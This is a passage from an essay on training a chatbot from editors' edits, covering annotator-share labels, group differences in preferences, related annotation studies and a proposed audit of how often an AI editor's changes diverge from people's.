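If the policy is instead trained to imitate what the editors left on the page, the same edits teach it to write A 60% of the time and B 40%. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains the mathematics for labels from several annotators. Let $p$ be the shares of annotators who chose each option and $q$ the model's probabilities. Training on the shares adjusts the model's raw scores according to $q-p$, which is zero when the two match. Training on one randomly chosen annotator's label has the same average effect, so a developer wouldn't need to pay ten people to edit every answer.

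Matching the shares makes sense for synonyms but not for facts. If 60% of editors overlooked the false claim about iron in the Earth's crust, the policy would learn to repeat it 60% of the time. A developer would first need to separate errors from matters of taste.

Averages also hide differences between groups. Suppose 80% of American editors would change "samoosa" and only 5% of South African editors would. If both groups are weighted equally, the average penalty is −0.425, which describes neither group. If they are weighted by population, the South African preference would have little effect on the average. Training a separate reward model for each group avoids this, but each model has less data to train on, and the developer must choose the groups and decide which model applies to which user.

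No published study appears to have trained a language model on graded labels from several people's edits, or on separate edit labels for different groups. *TLCR* has graded rewards, but they come from GPT-4 alone. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) trained models on the share of annotators who saw each emotion in a text. These models predicted the shares better than models trained on yes-or-no labels did, but were somewhat worse at predicting the yes-or-no labels. *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (2024) used marked spans of text, which are more like edits. One of its methods keeps every annotator's spans as separate training examples, because spans that many people mark should then give a stronger signal. Ali and colleagues' toxicity results also favoured keeping every rater's answer. These results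 make graded edit labels worth testing, but they don't show that such labels would produce a better chatbot.

### A small audit

A developer who already uses an AI editor could measure how far its labels differ from people's before choosing a remedy. In a workable audit, three people would each edit the same 200 answers, chosen at random from the current policy's output. The editors should come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. They would work separately, follow the same written instructions as the AI, and not see its edits. The sample would have to include answers that the AI left unchanged. Free editing took an average of just under 12 minutes per answer in Yang and colleagues' onPanda trial, so the 600 edits would take about 120 hours.

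The same comparison program would then label all the edits, and the developer would calculate how often each editor acts alone:

1. For each person, find the share of removed words that neither of the other two people changed. Average this over the three people to get $U_{\text{human}}$.
2. For the AI, find the share of removed words that neither person in a pair changed. Average this over the three possible pairs to get $U_{\text{AI}}$.
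3. Report $U_{\text{AI}}-U_{\text{human}}$, along with the number of words that each editor removed per 100.

Every editor should be compared with exactly two people, because a change is less likely to look unusual when more people could match it. The number of removed words also matters, because an editor could score well by changing almost nothing. If $U_{\text{AI}}$ were 60% and $U_{\text{human}}$ 35%, the AI would act alone considerably more often than a person. The margin of error should come from resampling whole answers, since several edits in one answer often have a single cause.

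Some of the changes that only the AI made may correct mistakes that all three people missed. To find out, other readers could look at the original sentences, mixed with sentences that nobody had changed, and say whether anything was wrong. They should not see the AI's replacements, because they are judging whether the original word was a mistake, not which word is better.

Finally, the developer should count the most common replacements in both directions. If the AI changed "about" to "approximately" thirty times and never the reverse, and readers found nothing wrong with "about", the developer could treat that replacement as neutral before training.
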